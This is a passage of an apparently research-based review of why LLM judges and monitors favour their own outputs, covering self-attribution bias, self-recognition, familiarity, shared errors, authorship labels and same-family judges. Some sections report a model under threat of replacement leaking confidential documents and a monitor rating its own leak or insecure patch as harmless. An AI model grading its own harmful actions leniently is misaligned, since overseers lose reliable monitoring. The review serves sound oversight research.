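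Denamganaï (2026) tested this question as a side check in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. A natural language autoencoder includes a model that writes an English description of another model's internal state. The judge read such a description and had to pick the one true account of a conversation from up to nine accounts, all written by Qwen2.5-7B.

The study measures how much the true description improves a judge's score, as a share of the gap between its score with an unrelated description and a perfect score. A judge with the same weights as the author closed 11.2% of that gap with the original description and 7.9% with a reworded one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an outside judge, closed 12.0% and 12.5%, so sharing the author's weights brought no advantage.

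This is weak evidence against self-preference, because a general preference for Qwen's writing would not lead a judge to choose one of Qwen's accounts over another. The outside judge is also a newer and probably better model, which could hide a small benefit from shared weights. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that a model understands its own text better than another model does.

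### The same patch in three places

All of these tests presented the output as supplied material. A coding assistant often works differently, because a user can simply ask it in the same conversation whether the code it just wrote is correct. Khullar and colleagues measured what this does to the verdict in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared a fresh context with two formats that present the output as the model's own:

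- In the same-turn format, the model writes the output and rates it within a single response.
- In the previous-turn format, the output appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The main test used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects. The researchers chose bugs that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that incorrect patches would be common. Each model wrote patches and rated how correct they were on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests determined which patches counted as correct.

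The researchers measured how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

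In the fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99, which means the judge put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 pairs in 100) in the previous-turn format, where the judge rated the patch one turn after the response that produced it, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) in the same-turn format, where it rated the patch within that response.

The AUROC fell because incorrect patches gained more than correct ones. General leniency, such as adding a point to every rating, would have kept the patches in the same order and left the AUROC unchanged. Suppose a team merges every patch rated 6 or higher, and that correct patches average 8 in a fresh context while incorrect ones average 3. If the averages rise to 8.5 and 5 in the model's own turn, correct patches will pass about as often as before, but many more incorrect ones will pass too.

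### Insecure code and leaked documents

The researchers also tested judgements of safety. They planted comments in project files that steered the models towards insecure code, and kept only the patches in which a model had followed them. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was presented as its own work. Since a careful reviewer should have rejected every patch, this is purely a loss of sensitivity. The test included no safe patches, so it can't show whether the judge also became better at approving them.

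Some individual ratings changed drastically. In a simulated office, a model under threat of replacement could email confidential documents to outsiders. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large increases were five to ten times less common than large decreases.

A monitor that usually rates leaks correctly but occasionally gives one a 0 will miss that leak at any threshold a developer is likely to choose, so such errors matter more than a small change in an average.

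### Why neither a label nor more reasoning explains the effect

Telling a model who wrote an output affected its judgment much less than where the output appeared in the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues kept the fresh context and changed only the stated author of a patch, a model's average ratings usually differed by at most half a point on the ten-point scale. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) found a similarly weak effect on accuracy, of at most 0.8 percentage points, when a model reviewed an earlier verdict labelled as its own or another model's.

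The researchers also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated insecure code. They found no consistent change in the bias, though it weakened in some cases with longer reasoning. They suggest that long reasoning may make the exchange less like a model rating what it has just written. This part of the study covers one model and one task, so other models may respond differently.

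Another possible explanation is that the fresh-context prompt sounds more critical. If so, putting patches in the judge's own turn should raise the ratings of other models' patches as much as those of the judge's own, but it usually did not. Across all pairings of judge and author, the largest increases were mostly where the two were the same model.

### Why tests on other models' outputs miss the problem

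Developers often test a model on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models before using it as a monitor. They can label the examples once and reuse them for every candidate monitor, but this kind of test hides self-attribution bias.

In the bug-fixing test, the AUROC in both self-attributed formats was 0.99 when the patches came from another model, but 0.89 or 0.92 when the monitor rated its own patches. A developer who tested the monitor only on another model's patches would wrongly conclude that it works just as well to ask for the rating in a follow-up question in the same conversation, which takes less compute because the model doesn't have to process the whole context again. Any threshold chosen on those test examples would also be wrong, because the monitor gives incorrect patches higher ratings when it wrote them itself.

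The pattern has exceptions. In 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, including phishing emails and fake virus warnings, many models rated actions as less risky when the actions appeared as their own, even though they hadn't produced them. Placing prepared essays on ethical questions in a model's own turn made three of the ten models more lenient on average, by up to 0.74 points, and seven stricter, by up to 2.42 points (Gemma 3 27B).

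The size of the effect in everyday use is also uncertain. The exchanges were short, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of steps before it reviews anything. Only the bug-fixing test had gold labels from a program. An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that can't run the code, so these patches may have been easier to classify than most.

That 0.99 does not prove that a fresh context solves the problem. In the checklist study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 judged its own programs in a fresh context and still wrongly passed 38% of the hidden tests that those programs failed. The tasks and measures differ. A judge can rank nearly every correct patch above every incorrect one and still approve a large share of the incorrect ones if its threshold is too low.

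### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied a related failure in which the model isn't asked to judge its output. The test places a wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" when the question is 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and the model continues from there. If the model reaches the right answer after the user's error but not after the identical error in its own response, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

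Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as a proportion:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's turn ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

Tsui measured how much less often language models recover from errors in their own turn than from the same errors in a user's message. This relative drop is called the blind spot. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The errors ranged from slips in trivial sums to faulty steps in longer solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

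Those errors were planted rather than made by the models. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from the user. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This figure is a lower bound on how many of their own errors they had the knowledge to catch. It also suggests that attributing real mistakes to the user would help models catch only a modest share of them, and that the large figure for planted errors is a poor guide to how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use.

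A difference in task can explain why the result for planted errors seems to conflict with that of Khullar and colleagues, who saw the effect shrink or vanish for text that the judge had not written. A request to rate a patch already encourages a model to criticize, while a half-finished response mostly encourages it to continue in the same way. The two positions in Tsui's test also differ in more than apparent authorship, because the model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message but continues the same response after an error in its own turn. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to conversational role rather than authorship.

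Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which shows that the models could often have corrected the error. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical response contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that do contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

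Models trained to reason step by step had small or negative blind spots. For example, one version of Llama 3.3 70B with such training solved 91.6% of a set of school maths problems after an error in its own turn and 88.9% after the same error in the user's message. This is compatible with the finding that a larger reasoning budget failed to reduce self-attribution bias, because practice at catching errors while solving a problem may not make a model stricter when it is asked to approve a finished patch.

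### When a model agrees with itself

A model's favourable verdict on its own output may be a risk, but it can also be a sign that the model applies the same standard when judging as when writing, which a developer would want if the standard were right. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this agreement in ten models, using 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields.

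In each of the 12 tests, a model produces something that should meet a condition, then judges in a separate request whether it does. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer its own question. If it picks another option, its answer is inconsistent with its rewrite. The test compares the model only with itself, so it doesn't require a gold label.

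Some agreement happens by chance, so the researchers rescale the results:

Adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a yes/no test, where chance agreement is 50%, a model that agrees with itself 95% of the time scores (0.95 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. The average over all models ranged from 0.60 to 0.91 on the six tests about examples and properties of a concept. Individual models varied more. Mistral Large scored a perfect 1.00 when it checked whether its example had a given property, but −0.44, worse than chance, when it had to produce a non-example of the concept and then recognise it as a non-example.

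Mancoridis and Hitzig then found that models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians, after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. The estimated odds of repeating a mistake were about 12% higher with a 0.1 rise in adjusted agreement.

That estimate depends on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept did not predict whether the model made mistakes about it. The data are also observational, and the tests don't fully separate consistency from a general tendency to answer yes. The result is too uncertain to justify choosing a less consistent model, but it also doesn't support the common assumption that a model is more reliable when its second pass agrees with its first.

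The confirmed mistakes about triage, the decision on how urgently someone needs care, resemble the heartburn reply. The answers are roughly right but leave out when to seek emergency help. One of the tests that contributed most to the overall association involves a similar gap, with a model having to write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge it.

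## Why would a model favour its own output?

A judge may approve its own bad answer because of who wrote it, how it reads, what it claims, or what the prompt says about its author. These four explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the judge approves its own heartburn reply | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | It can tell that it wrote the reply | Disguising the author |
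| Familiarity | The wording is close to what it would expect | Comparing the reply with equally predictable text by other models |
| Shared errors | It still believes the symptom is probably heartburn | Comparing the reply with the same mistake by another model |
| Authorship labels | The prompt tells it that it wrote the reply | Removing the label |

### Recognising its own writing

The best-known evidence for self-recognition comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B summarise news articles from two collections. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate requests which it had written and which it preferred. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the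 model's confidence in its own summary.

GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, while the other two models did little better than chance. All three were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. But the result depended heavily on the format. When GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, it put the probability that it had written the summary at 4% for its own and 20% for Llama 2's.

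The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples of the recognition question and measured both abilities again. As a control, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. These are GPT-3.5's results on the collection with the longer summaries, which are three or four lines long.

| What GPT-3.5 was trained to do | Confidence that it wrote its own summary | Preference for its own summary |
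|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48% | 43% |
| Recognise its own summary | 96% | 97% |
| Pick the more readable summary | 62% | 63% |
| Pick the longer summary | 17% | 19% |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 18% | 17% |
| Always answer "1" | 50% | 50% |

Recognition and preference rose together, and the effect carried over to new material. After training on the other collection, which has single-sentence summaries, GPT-3.5 still reached 74% and 75% on this one. The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker. The paper reports that the model passed 90% accuracy after training, but the average confidence in the paper's table is between 45% and 79%.

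The training clearly changed GPT-3.5's preferences, but it is less clear that it did so through self-recognition. In the control rows, training a model to pick longer summaries shouldn't have taught it anything about authorship, yet its recognition and preference scores both fell sharply, to nearly the same level. Panickssery and colleagues count the control models as further support because they fit the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. But the two questions use almost the same prompt, and both ask for the answer "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking it whichever question is asked, and a model trained to pick its own summary may do the same. The scores would then move together without recognition causing preference. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove their causal claim.

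They checked one alternative explanation, that training had improved the models' summaries and the models were right to prefer them. Training had not improved the summaries, since judges slightly preferred the ones from before it.

When asked which text it wrote, a model without special training may name the one it thinks is best. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in ten models. They had models write "security questions", then tested whether a model could pick out its own answer from a set of alternatives. No model did so consistently. The models seemed to choose the answer they thought best, regardless of its source, and they largely agreed on which models gave the best answers. If models answer questions about authorship this way, preference produces apparent recognition, not the other way round.

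The checklist study by Pombal and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They asked nine open models whether each output was their own, then split the models' own outputs by the answer. On code, the overestimation ratio was 1.88 for programs the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. Judges were therefore stricter than usual with their own failures when they took them for another model's work. The gap was much smaller on the other two benchmarks, at 1.16 against 1.09 for instructions that a program can check and 1.01 against 0.78 for medical answers. Recognition may have caused the leniency on code, but a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one may also be more likely to claim it as its own.

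In the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed to distinguish intended from unintended outputs by checking the text against traces of their earlier intentions. This mechanism could help explain self-attribution bias, where the judge has just written the output in the same conversation. It is harder to see how it would work in a fresh context, which has no earlier intention to check against.

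Most of the self-preference described in earlier sections appeared in fresh contexts, without any prompt to think about authorship. Ansari and colleagues told their eight judges not to infer which model had written an answer, but all eight still ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Either the judges recognise their own text without being asked to, or their preference doesn't depend on recognising it. The summaries that started this line of research don't show which is true, because the measured self-preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on them turned negative when Roytburg and colleagues applied their stand-in control.

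### Predictable text

A judge could favour its own text without any sense of authorship if it likes text that it finds predictable. The standard measure of predictability is perplexity. As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on everything before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

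Suppose a reply to the user with the tight chest begins with "Call an ambulance", and the judge gives the three words probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, and the perplexity is 0.36^(−1/3), or about 1.4. If the reply instead gives the same advice in words the judge finds less likely, such as "Summon paramedics promptly", with probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. This is the perplexity the judge would have if it chose each word from ten equally likely ones.

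A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it, meaning that the text is predictable to that model. If a model gives higher scores to low-perplexity text when it acts as a judge, it will tend to favour its own output, but it should score equally predictable text by other models just as highly.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They first measured self-preference in eight judges and found the most in GPT-4, which agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

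The 52-point difference, the study's measure of bias, is probably too high. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. A vote against a model that usually wins is more likely to be a mistake or a matter of taste, so even an unbiased judge would disagree with such votes more often.

To test the role of familiarity, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared each judge's choices with the voters' choices. If people also prefer predictable text, perhaps because it is clearer, a judge's preference for it would not alone count against the judge. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, at a given difference in perplexity, the results were much the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer.

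This is good evidence that familiarity matters for those judges, but they were small open models from 2023. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were not among them because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, so the explanation was never tested on the judge with the strongest bias. The team later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did, but they judged only other models' answers, so the result is not direct evidence about self-preference.

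One of the study's examples suggests a cause other than predictable wording. A user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 simply gives a list, while GPT-4 first explains that it is a language model and can't see the user's surroundings. The human voter and GPT-3.5 prefer the plain list, but GPT-4 prefers its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may judge two good answers by how well they follow the policies it has learned. Training a model to add such disclaimers could also teach it to value them.

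Pombal and colleagues conclude that perplexity is less related to self-preference than recognition is. They sorted the outputs into four groups by each judge's perplexity and calculated the overestimation ratio within each group. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 within each group. In the lowest-perplexity group, it was 1.48 on code, 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on checkable instructions.

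The code result counts against familiarity as a full explanation, but the test is rough. A judge's own outputs were rarely outside the most predictable quarter, so the ratios for the other three quarters are too uncertain to use. Even within the most predictable quarter, a judge's own text may be more predictable than the rest. The ratio for code also has a wide interval, from 1.10 to 2.61. The result for checkable instructions is what the familiarity explanation predicts. Awuni and colleagues recorded similar probabilities to see whether they explain favouritism towards a model family.

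The ratio was more strongly linked to length on code, where it rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because faults are harder to find in a long program. Neither recognition nor familiarity directly predicts this rise.

### The same mistake twice

A model's judgement of its own output depends on the text's claims as well as its predictable wording and recognisable style. A model that takes a wrong step when writing an answer will often accept that step when checking it, because it relies on the same mistaken belief both times.

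Suppose a judge grades 100 of its own wrong answers and 100 wrong answers by other models. It applies the same standard to both. If it shares the false belief behind an answer, it passes the answer 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it still misses the mistake 20% of the time. Let s be the share of the wrong answers whose false belief the judge holds when it grades them. Then:

Share of wrong answers passed = s × 0.9 + (1 − s) × 0.2

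For the judge's own answers, s might be 0.8 rather than 1, because models don't always repeat their mistakes. The judge then passes 0.72 + 0.04 = 76% of these answers. If s is 0.3 for other models' answers, it passes 0.27 + 0.14 = 41%. Its overestimation ratio is therefore 76 ÷ 41, or about 1.9, even though it never considers who wrote an answer. Nine of the twelve judges in the checklist study had lower ratios on code.

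The same reasoning applies to correct answers. In Jin and colleagues' medical image tests, models were more likely to accept an answer when they had written it, whether it was right or wrong.

The value of 0.8 for a judge's own mistakes is realistic, since the models in that study repeated a wrong answer, or gave a compatible one, 79% of the time. The value of 0.3 for other models' mistakes may be too low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by random choice among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, against about 13% by chance. Models don't need similar training to agree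 in this way, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

If s were 0.6 for other models, the judge in the example would pass 62% of their wrong answers. The gap between that rate and the rate for its own wrong answers would shrink from 35 points to 14, so the judge would look less biased even though it caught fewer mistakes.

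Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors affect scores by using one model's answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A model marked against its own answers would get full marks, however many were wrong.

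Judges also make some of the same grading mistakes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were all wrong about the same 51 items, 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Pombal and colleagues found that judges agreed more than expected by chance even on checklist items that every author model had failed. The right verdict on these items is always "failed", so the extra agreement can only come from judges wrongly passing the same items.

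But a shared belief can't fully explain the preference. When Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' wrong answers with the same wrong answers from other models, Llama 3.3 70B and two larger Qwen models still preferred their own by 8 to 14 points. Many requests also have no single right answer for a judge to be mistaken about. In those cases, something in the text or the prompt must explain the preference.

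### "Your own selection"

To test the effect of a label, researchers need material that reveals as little as possible about its author. Chae and colleagues avoided generated text by using a pool of 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. They had each of ten models select the 20 most useful sentences for a single story, and repeat this 30 times. None of the resulting 300 sets contained a model's own wording.

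The models' choices still differed enough that a simple program, by comparing each set of choices with the others, identified the model behind it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. A judge could therefore in principle recognise its own output from the choices, though not from the style.

In the first experiment, all ten models rated every set three times without labels. They used seven-point scales for originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on one another, and how well the set would work as a story. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. But some models selected better sets than others, and some judges were more generous, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that adjusts for both.

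After this adjustment, judges still gave their own sets 0.18 extra points. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between sets and put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Without those two, the bonus fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.06. The only clear effect left was a small penalty on originality.

Leaving out two judges after seeing their ratings is somewhat suspect, so the researchers ran another analysis that kept all ten and allowed the bonus to differ between judges. They again found no significant average self-preference, but the bonus varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality rated. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down, even though the average is near zero.

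The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers chose 40 pairs of sets that it had scored nearly equally, each with one set of its own and one by another model. The judge then rated each set twice, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as "another language model", so one of the two labels was false.

| Who made the set | Average score, labelled as the judge's own | Average score, labelled as another model's |
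|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points on average, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under "your own selection". The next table compares their scores under each label with those for the same sets without labels.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
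| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Averaged over the ten judges, the label "your own selection" adds about 0.15 points and "another language model" subtracts about 0.28, so most of the effect is a penalty for other models. Some of that penalty may come from a bias against language models in general, since the label marks the set as a language model's as well as someone else's. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated text highest under the label "expert", then "human", then "LLM", and lowest under "unknown". Testing a label such as "another person" would have shown how much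 of the penalty comes from the set not being the judge's own.

The researchers repeated the label test with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a common style. Labelling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. The label also raised scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 points. A judge may associate its own work with bold ideas that are hard to carry out, though the study didn't test this.

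Chae and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it, but it didn't favour them when they were unlabelled. This is a weak test of the perplexity explanation, because people had set the wording and the study didn't measure perplexity. The team considers its results closer to the self-recognition explanation, in the broad sense that a judge responds to what it takes to be its own, whether it infers this or reads it in the prompt.

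*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that a model's self-preference depends more on the identity it is given than on which model it actually is. Eight models linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives more than with competitors'. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, the preference followed the assigned identity. However, the study measured word associations rather than how models judge outputs.

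### Why naming the author often changes little

Other studies have found only small effects of naming the author, or even a slight fall in self-preference.

| Study and material | What the judge was told | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story elements | "Your own selection" or "another language model" | 0.43 points, about 7% of the scale |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | The same kind of label | 0.20 points, about 2% of the scale |
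| Khullar and colleagues, code patches | A stated author | Usually 0.5 points at most, about 5% of the scale |
| Panickssery and colleagues, one-sentence summaries | Correct or swapped sources | GPT-4 preferred its own 73% with correct labels, 32% with swapped ones |
| Panickssery and colleagues, longer summaries | Correct or swapped sources | GPT-4 preferred its own 94% with correct labels, 89% with swapped ones |
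| Ansari and colleagues, medical answers | Real model names on all eight answers | Self-preference fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. Khullar and colleagues call their label effect small because moving the patch into the judge's own turn had a much larger effect. As a share of the scale, the label effect could be nearly as large as the effect on story elements and larger than the effect on research proposals.

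The studies also differ in whether they used false labels. Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its true author's name. A correct name can't add much if the judge already favours its own text for other reasons. With the news summaries, for example, GPT-4 preferred its own one-sentence summaries 71% of the time without labels and 73% with correct ones. Only swapped labels had a large effect. Ansari and colleagues might have found a larger effect if they had swapped the names in their medical study.

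A real name also differs from the label "your own" because it only marks an answer as the judge's own if the judge knows which model it is. The medical study's prompt gave every judge the role of "an expert US physician". Names also carry reputations. In an experiment that Chae and colleagues describe, the label "Claude" raised scores from judges in general and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini appeared to mark itself down. According to *UDA*, an earlier study found that real names reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in smaller ones.

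Finally, a judge may rely more on a label when it has little other evidence. Nobody can run a test on a set of story elements, and a one-sentence summary gives a judge little to compare. Swapping the labels changed GPT-4's preference by 41 points for the one-sentence summaries but only by 5 for the longer ones. If this explanation is right, labels should also have weak effects for detailed medical answers and for code. But swapping the labels had no clear effect on Llama 2 for either set of summaries, so this can't be a general rule. Testing the explanation would require showing the same judges the same labels on material that ranges from easy to hard to check.

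### Which explanations can be separated?

Labels are the easiest factor to isolate, because a researcher can change the label without changing the text. They can shift a verdict, but they can't explain self-preference in a blind test, which has no label. That rules them out as the cause of GPT-5's leniency towards its own code and of the medical rankings, which both came from blind tests.

When a task has a right answer, researchers can separate shared errors from a preference for the text itself by comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answer and another model's answer with the same mistake. In studies that made this comparison, the apparent bias disappeared for some judges and partly remained for others. For open-ended answers, the nearest equivalent to a shared error is a shared standard, such as GPT-4's preference for opening with a disclaimer. It is much harder to find another model's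 answer that meets exactly the same standard but differs in every other way.

Current evidence can't separate self-recognition from familiarity as causes of self-preference. A judge might recognise its own text because the text is predictable to it, in which case both explanations describe the same process. Changing the wording doesn't separate them either, since it makes the text both harder to recognise and less predictable. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that the preference returned when they removed more of the differences in style. Neither explanation predicts that return if recognition and familiarity depend only on surface style.

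A better test would use texts by other models that are as predictable to the judge as its own, and separately ask the judge who wrote each one. If familiarity is the cause, the judge should favour all the predictable texts equally, whereas if recognition is the cause, it should favour those it identifies as its own, even when it is wrong. Pombal and colleagues measured both perplexity and recognition for the same nine judges, but analysed them separately.

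## Is a different model from the same family a safe replacement for the judge?

Using a different model as the judge removes one possible cause of self-preference, since the judge did not write the output. A model from the same family is a convenient choice because the developer often already has access to it. But models in the same family share much of their training, so the judge may favor the same style as the author model and make the same factual mistakes.

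### Why independence matters

Suppose the author model approves 20% of dangerous replies like the heartburn one, and a second judge also approves 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous reply gets past both only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, it gets past both 20% of the time and the second judge adds nothing. In between, the result depends on the correlation φ between their errors. If each judge misses a share p:

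Share that both approve = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured φ for models that had to classify how one sentence relates to another. φ was about 0.44 for each of the two pairs from the same developer and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different developers. With those values, 11.0% of the dangerous replies would get past both the author model and a sibling, compared with 10.2% for the author model and an outside judge. So a sibling was a poor second check on this task, and a model from another company was hardly better. The gap between the two kinds of pair was about twice as large when the same models compared responses.

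*Chain-of-Models* (2026) found a clearer advantage for outside judges. Qwen2.5-72B was right on 66.5% of factual questions when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority, and having a second Qwen model check its verdicts raised this to 74.0%. GPT-4o was a better checker than the second Qwen model on three of the four kinds of misleading cue.

Both studies concern shared errors. Whether a judge gives its relatives' answers more credit than an unrelated judge would is a separate question.

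### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues tested this in their study of four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), in which no judge graded its own output. A judge from each family compared answers to 194 prompts from three chat benchmarks. Each judge compared all six pairs of families in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order.

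To control for answer quality, the team used the column comparison. It takes the support a family's answers received from the related judge and compares it with the average from the other three judges.

| Author's family | Support from the related judge | Average support from the other three | Lift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
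| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |

The average lift is 6.7 points. For comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for chat models, was 1.09 points, although that gap is in win rate, which is a different quantity. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as a competitor, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

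Differences in consistency between judges could explain some of the measured lift without favouritism, but not most of it. A judge that mostly follows the order of the answers gives every family close to 50%, while a judge less affected by order separates strong answers from weak ones more sharply. Qwen was the most consistent judge and also wrote the best answers, so a Qwen judge would give Qwen high support even without favouritism. If the judges differed only in how often their verdicts stayed the same when the order changed, the lift would be roughly 2.5 points for Qwen, 1.4 for Gemma, 0.4 for Llama and slightly less than zero for Yi, going by the paper's figures.

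Order effects also hide some favouritism, because a pair whose verdict changes with the order counts as a tie and adds nothing to the lift. This happened in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% of the pairs Gemma judged. A judge that guessed would reverse its verdict half the time, so Gemma must often have chosen by position. The average lift was 21.1 points in the pairs with a stable verdict, but that subset contains far more of Qwen's judgments than Gemma's, so this figure is no better an estimate.

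The team also checked the result against human verdicts on 400 pairs. They dropped one of three annotators under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (0.48, where 1 is perfect). Adding their verdicts to a statistical model did not weaken the family effect. Labels this noisy may not reflect real differences in quality, but the column comparison depends on them less than most designs do, because every judge saw the same answers.

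The effect fell to 4.6 points with smaller judges and to 3.7 without the Qwen judge. All the models date from 2024, and the study covers no closed models or tasks with checkable answers.

Evidence from newer models is thin and mixed. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged models' explanations of how parts of a neural network work, and neither consistently favoured its own family. On one of two measures, each scored its own family higher than the other judge did, by 6 points for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Gemini. On the other, GPT-5.4 scored its own explanations 10 points lower than Gemini did, partly because it was stricter with nearly every model. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same comparison on small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and called the family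 preferences "rather small". Pombal and colleagues, however, found that judges favoured other models from their own family even when they used checklists.

### How much does familiar wording explain?

A judge may favour answers from another model in its family because those answers are more predictable to it. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability from the first 400 characters of each answer. Their figures correspond to a perplexity of about 2 when the judge and the answering model shared a family and about 4 when they did not, so the judge gave each token in a same-family answer roughly twice the probability, on average.

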